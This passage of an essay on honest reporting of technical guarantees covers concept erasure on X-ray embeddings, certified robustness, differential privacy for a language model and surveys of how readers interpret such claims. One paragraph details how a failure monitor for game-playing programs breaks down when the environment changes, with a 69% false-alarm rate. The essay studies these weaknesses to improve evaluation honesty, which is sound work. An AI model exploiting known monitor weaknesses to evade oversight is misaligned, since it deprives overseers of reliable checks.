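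The way researchers select an attacker also affects how much leakage they report. He et al. repeated their X-ray experiment with two other image models. Their main results use whichever attacker did better on a small validation set, which in some runs was a linear probe. After erasure, the attackers selected this way scored 0.671 and 0.648 at detecting a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, while neural networks alone scored 0.723 and 0.731. The paper reports both sets of figures and explains the difference, but a summary with only the first set would understate the leak.

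### Tests that can't fail

Some tests add nothing to a report because the method guarantees the result. For example, the linear probe had to score 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE.

A test result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its embeddings hide the chest tube from every kind of model. The linear probe is certain to score 0.5 if they do, but also if a neural network can still find the tube, so that score doesn't change the odds. By contrast, the 520 harmless responses in Kaur's example did change the odds.

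The probe is still worth running to check the software, because any other score would mean the eraser had a bug. Its result belongs under the fifth item on the list, as evidence that the code does what the proof assumes.

He and colleagues recommend that hospitals report, for each diagnosis, how well nonlinear attackers do on new patients alongside what the diagnosis alone reveals, because an average across diagnoses can hide a group in which the attack works well. They advise hospitals concerned about such attackers to use a nonlinear eraser designed for the task, or to limit access through contracts and technical controls.

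### Four claims, rewritten

Each of the following claims contains some truth but would mislead most readers. The first is about erasure.

"We have removed all trace of chest tubes from these X-ray embeddings."

An accurate version would be:

> On the X-rays we used to fit the eraser, no linear model trained with a convex loss can predict a chest tube better than a constant guess, but other kinds of model still can. On new patients, attackers who knew the diagnosis scored 0.870 at detecting the tube before erasure and 0.771 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

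The hospital manager can ignore the first sentence and still learn from the rest that the embeddings aren't safe to publish.

A company might describe the ImageNet classifier built by Carlini and colleagues in 2022 as "certified robust against adversarial attack". A better description is:

> In a test on 1,000 photographs, the classifier labelled 71% correctly, with a certificate that no change with an L2 size below 0.5 could alter the label. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness level. The certificate doesn't cover stickers, rotations or shadows, and it doesn't show that a picture is genuine. We haven't tested those attacks on this classifier, but shadow-like changes fooled an earlier classifier of the same kind.

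The last sentence shows what to write when the developer has no result of their own for the sixth item. Leaving the item out would suggest there was nothing to report.

For a language model trained with VaultGemma's budget, the overclaim might be "This model can't reveal your data, because we trained it with differential privacy." The budget actually supports this:

> Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular passage of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, was in the training data. No matter how they study the model, they can become at most about 88% sure that it was. If your writing fills ten such passages, the guarantee for all of it together is close to worthless. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts about you that many other people wrote down.

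This version doesn't mention epsilon at all. An expert would want the exact epsilon and delta, but they can go in the full report.

The last example is the monitor that Cao and colleagues tested on programs that play Seaquest. "It catches 95% of failures, with at most 3% false alarms" uses two correct figures, but they come from different conditions. An accurate version would be:

> When we changed the game, the monitor missed 5% of the programs' failures and raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the program still worked. In the original game, it raised false alarms on at most 3% of runs. We don't know how it would do with other changes or other games.

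A buyer who read only the first version might expect to check a few false alarms a day, then have to check most harmless cases whenever the environment changed.

### What readers understand

Two large surveys have tested how people interpret descriptions of differential privacy. In *"I need a better description"* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that differential privacy can prevent, and were more willing to share information when those leaks were less likely. But organisations' own descriptions raised expectations haphazardly, and some of those expectations were wrong for some systems.

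The term "differential privacy" covers systems with very different weak points. In the central model, an organisation collects everyone's true answers and adds noise before it publishes anything. In the local model, each person's own device adds noise before sending the answer. A hacker who breaks into the organisation's database gets the true answers in the central model but only noisy ones in the local model. "We protect your data with differential privacy" is true of both, so readers have to guess which one they are getting.

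In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways to explain epsilon. They gave 963 people a hypothetical choice about sharing data and one of several explanations. Two gave odds, one in words and one as a picture, and a third showed noisy sample outputs. The researchers measured whether people understood the risk, how well they felt they understood it, and how confident they were about deciding. The odds worked better than the sample outputs or a standard description that left epsilon out.

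An explanation of the coin-flip survey that uses odds could read, "If your true answer is yes, 75 out of 100 people like you will be recorded as saying yes. If it is no, 25 out of 100 will." Using the same total both times probably helps, since Cyffers cites research in which many people failed to recognise that 1 in 10 is as large as 10 in 100. She also suggests that people may judge how much new information changes a probability, which is what epsilon limits, more naturally than they judge the probability itself. She knows of no formal study of this idea.

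These results support explaining a guarantee by what an attacker could learn, as the rewritten privacy claim does. They are weaker evidence about other guarantees, because people may interpret a certified radius or a miss rate quite differently. What people say in a survey about sharing data may also differ from what they do.

Single words can also mislead. Cullen and colleagues argue that "certified" strongly suggests an absolute improvement in security, regardless of the stated limits. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a common and dangerous belief that "synthetic" data is automatically private, although the models that generate it can copy details from real records. Safe ratings such as TL-15 are better names because they at least include the number of minutes the safe is rated to resist attack.

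### Do caveats put people off?

One objection is that nobody will read all this. NIST's draft was written partly for policymakers, but the World Privacy Forum (2024) commented that many of them wouldn't find it easy to follow, and that terms such as "query model" and "privacy loss budget" could lose their exact meaning for them.

The objection is right about the full list, but most readers don't need it. A developer can publish a few plain sentences with a link to a complete report. The short version should keep any caveat that would change the reader's decision. The hospital has to mention neural networks, because they determine whether the embeddings are safe to publish. A maker of certified classifiers can usually leave rounding errors to the full report if they affect only the very edge of the radius.

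The study of the prototype register offers some support for publishing in layers. Most of its 16 participants learned something new about deployments they already knew, and a few learned from second-tier entries. Besides epsilon, they considered the protected unit, the trust assumptions and whether the project was worth doing. However, 14 of them had doctorates and the researchers recruited through professional contacts, so the study is weak evidence about policymakers or the public.

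A certificate from an independent auditor would be even shorter. It would help people who can't assess the details, as Near and Darais hope, but it could also create the false confidence that Cullen and colleagues fear. An auditor could reduce this risk by printing the main limit on the certificate, for example "tested against linear models only".

The other objection is that honesty discourages adoption. Participants in the register study worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. Cyffers fears that organisations could turn to less safe methods if only proved guarantees have to list their limits. A company that removes names from a dataset and calls it "anonymised" has no theorem and so no assumptions to disclose, which can make its claim look stronger than a carefully worded privacy budget.

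The fairest remedy is to ask everyone for the same seven items. A company whose defence has no proof would have to report that the adversary class is unknown and the proved bound is "none", and describe the strongest attack anyone has tried. A buyer comparing that report with one for a proved defence would probably see the value of the proof more clearly than if both companies had simply promised security.

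The 2023 survey also gives some reason to think that giving people numbers doesn't discourage them from sharing data. Respondents who received information about epsilon were more willing to share than those who read the standard description. They became less willing as the protection got weaker, as they should if they understood the guarantee.
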